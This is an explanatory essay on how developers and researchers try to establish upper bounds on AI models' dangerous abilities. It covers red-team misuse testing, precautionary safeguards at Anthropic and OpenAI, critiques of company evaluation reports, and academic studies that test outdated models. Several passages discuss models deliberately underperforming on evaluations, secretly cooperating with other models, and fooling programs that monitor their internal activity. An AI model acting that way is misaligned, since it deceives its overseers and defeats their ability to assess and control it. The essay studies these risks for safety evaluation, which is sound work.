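Developers try to allow for future improvement by watching for easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a developer might treat basic hacking skills as a warning that advanced ones are coming. This works only if the easier ability appears early enough for the developer to test for it and respond before the dangerous one appears. But the same improvement in training might produce both abilities at once.

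The argument needs all four premises to be true. If a developer were 90% sure of each, and the premises were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%.

### When testers can stand in for users

Redwood Research is more hopeful than Barnett and Thiergart. It says a capability evaluation should produce an upper bound on how much harm a model could do in a particular setting, and that developers can get this bound by having testers try hard to misuse the model. The testers should be at least as capable as the people the developer is worried about. If the testers fail, those people would probably fail too.

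For example, a developer worried about terrorists acting alone might employ 100 full-time testers. They would probably outnumber the terrorists who might try, and each would probably be more skilled. They would not be more capable than everyone in the world who works on AI, and someone else might publish a better method next month. But the testers could read what the terrorists read, so they could repeat their tests with the new method.

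Repeating the tests protects people only if the developer can still act on the results. The developer can add safeguards or withdraw access while the model runs on its own computers, but not after someone steals the model or the developer publishes its parameters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, publishing a model's parameters or letting users train it can therefore require a new assessment.

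Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle establish whether people can misuse an existing model, if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training. They object that current testing falls well short of this, and that determined governments could probably steal the leading models. So both sides agree on what a bound on misuse would require and disagree mainly about how close developers are to providing one. The bound would only need to cover what certain people could do with the model, not everything the model could ever do, just as the detectives don't need to show that the witness could never learn French.

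The disagreement is deeper when the danger comes from a model acting on its own, because no group of people can stand in for it. Redwood Research suggests replacing the model with a copy that the developer has trained to do its best, which should show what the original could do if it might be holding back. This works only if the training covers the tasks on which the model might hold back. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the copy on five chosen at random and tests it on the rest. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, secretly cooperating with other models, there is an even chance that the training did not include that task, and the copy may then fail it as the original did.

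A model would have difficulty hiding its abilities by deliberately underperforming. If it underperforms on only a few important tasks, those scores will look odd beside its others. If it underperforms on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to make it more useful will probably train the habit away. But this reasoning is weak for unusual abilities, such as fooling a program that monitors the model's internal activity, because nobody knows what score to expect.

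Barnett and Thiergart reply that developers can't train a model on examples nobody has, such as software flaws of a type no human knows about. Redwood Research concedes that researchers can check a method only by seeing whether it recovers performance they have already observed.

Barnett and Thiergart go too far if they mean that failed tests never support an upper bound on a model's abilities. A model that can't write a coherent paragraph, for example, can't plan a complicated cyberattack. Such a judgement relies on a wide gap between what the model does and what the harm would require. Their argument is much stronger for the leading models, where that gap is narrow or has closed.

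### Acting as if the ability were present

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can still protect people by using the safeguards the ability would require. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people who have basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

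Anthropic made this decision without claiming to have found the ability. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

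The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required Anthropic to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds before releasing it under ordinary safeguards. If Anthropic hadn't yet shown this, it had to apply the stricter safeguards, as it explained when it announced the decision.

This approach still needs upper bounds on ability. Anthropic also had to decide that Claude Opus 4 did not require the next set of safeguards, ASL-4, and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not require ASL-3. If developers treated every ability as present until someone proved its absence, they would have to guard even the weakest chatbot as if it had expert knowledge of weapons. A precautionary rule makes an upper bound easier to defend by requiring a wide gap between the model's ability and the threshold, but it doesn't help developers decide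 how wide that gap should be.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework counts a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It moved work on Astra into more isolated computer systems, monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent, and paused any work that didn't yet meet the new rules.

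Such precautions delay development and require more computing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. If Astra turned out to lack the ability, much of this delay and computing would have been unnecessary. But if a company waited for proof, that proof might come from a real attack, so the precautions are easier to justify when the possible harm is very large.

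### How current policies word the standard

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, most companies' policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and compare test results with them. The policies differ on what a low score shows.

In its framework, OpenAI calls any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Its testers are supposed to approximate what an attacker could achieve by using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Yet if the automated test results stay below the levels OpenAI has chosen as warnings, its internal safety group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The group would then be treating a lower bound on the model's abilities as an upper bound, which is reasonable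 only if OpenAI has set the warning levels low enough to allow for everything its testers missed.

Anthropic has moved away from relying on inability. In 2024 it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement for a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and it told testers to match the effort they expected from attackers. It later concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

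The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. For models that might commit sabotage, Anthropic expects this argument to rely heavily on the models' limitations at first. As those limitations become harder to demonstrate, it expects developers to add other evidence, such as restrictions on what the models can access, monitoring of what they do, and signs that they aren't inclined to deceive. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them all if its competitors don't.

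Google DeepMind (2025) describes its tests as early warnings and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI still bases its decisions about the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

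### Whether companies' reports support their conclusions

Companies usually publish their test results when they release a model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and objects that the reports seldom explain how the results show that a model is safe.

One of his cases is OpenAI's report on biological risks from o3, a model released in 2025. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats, which implied that o3 had not reached that threshold. The report gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. O3 did so well on one that OpenAI described the test as close to saturated, meaning that it could hardly register further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched human experts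 or did substantially better. OpenAI did not explain why it still judged the model to be below the threshold, or what result would have changed that judgement.

High scores on these tests don't prove that o3 could help a beginner make a weapon, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from guiding a beginner through it. But an argument that the model *lacks* the ability requires evidence that it failed a necessary task, and none of the four tests provides that. OpenAI's framework allows its safety group to consider other evidence, such as expert opinion and laboratory studies, so the company may have had good reasons, but outsiders couldn't assess any it didn't publish.

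One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that companies may be right to set very high thresholds. Current tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, so high scores may exaggerate how useful it would be in practice. This defence is plausible, but it would make the claim of safety depend on the model's poor memory and inability to keep learning. A company that relies on these weaknesses should say so and test for them.

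Stein-Perlman also argued that companies' tests bring out too little of what their models can do. On part of a test of AI research, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The gap between METR's score and Anthropic's for that version is ten times the improvement between versions. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap may not be entirely due to Anthropic's weaker methods.

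Anthropic's current policy addresses part of the criticism. It requires the company to publish a report every three to six months explaining how it reached its conclusions about risk, and in some cases to have outside experts review the reasoning.

### Old models and claims about "AI"

Academic researchers also publish many claims about what AI can't do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They used a language model to extract most of the information because there were too many papers for people to read.

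One study compared the best model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. It used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

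The size of the gap is uncertain because few papers give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may also be more careful than most in other ways, so the gap for the rest could be larger. Either way, the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one its authors could have used.

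The papers also left out settings that affect performance. Only 21% of full papers on models that can reason step by step before answering stated whether this feature was on. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without step-by-step reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract would reasonably assume that this applies to the best system available today.

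Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, and their effects are independent, the model will show only 39% of what it could do. In practice the effects overlap, so this figure is only an illustration.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models, and they stress that a paper's findings about an old model may still be true of newer ones. A model's age matters more when it fails a test than when it passes. If a model from 2023 could summarise a medical record, its successors almost certainly can too, but if it failed to diagnose a rare disease, that tells us little about whether they would fail.

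The table gives the evidence that different claims need and the mistake people most often make with each.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | A genuine success, with the tools and number of attempts stated | Counting a memorised or lucky answer |
| The model does this kind of task reliably | A high score on a random sample of varied tasks, with a margin of error | Reporting the best of many attempts |
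| The model can't do this task in this set-up | Repeated failures in which the model was trying and had enough computing time | Leaving the set-up out of the conclusion |
| These people couldn't use the model to cause this harm | Failure by testers at least as able as them, on tasks that every route to the harm requires, with new tests when methods improve | Treating a low benchmark score as the model's limit |
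| The model couldn't cause this harm on its own | A wide gap between its abilities and what the harm requires, and evidence that it isn't holding back | Assuming that testers have found everything the model could do |
| AI can't do this | Failure by the best current systems, with good tools and all settings reported | Generalising from an old or weak model |
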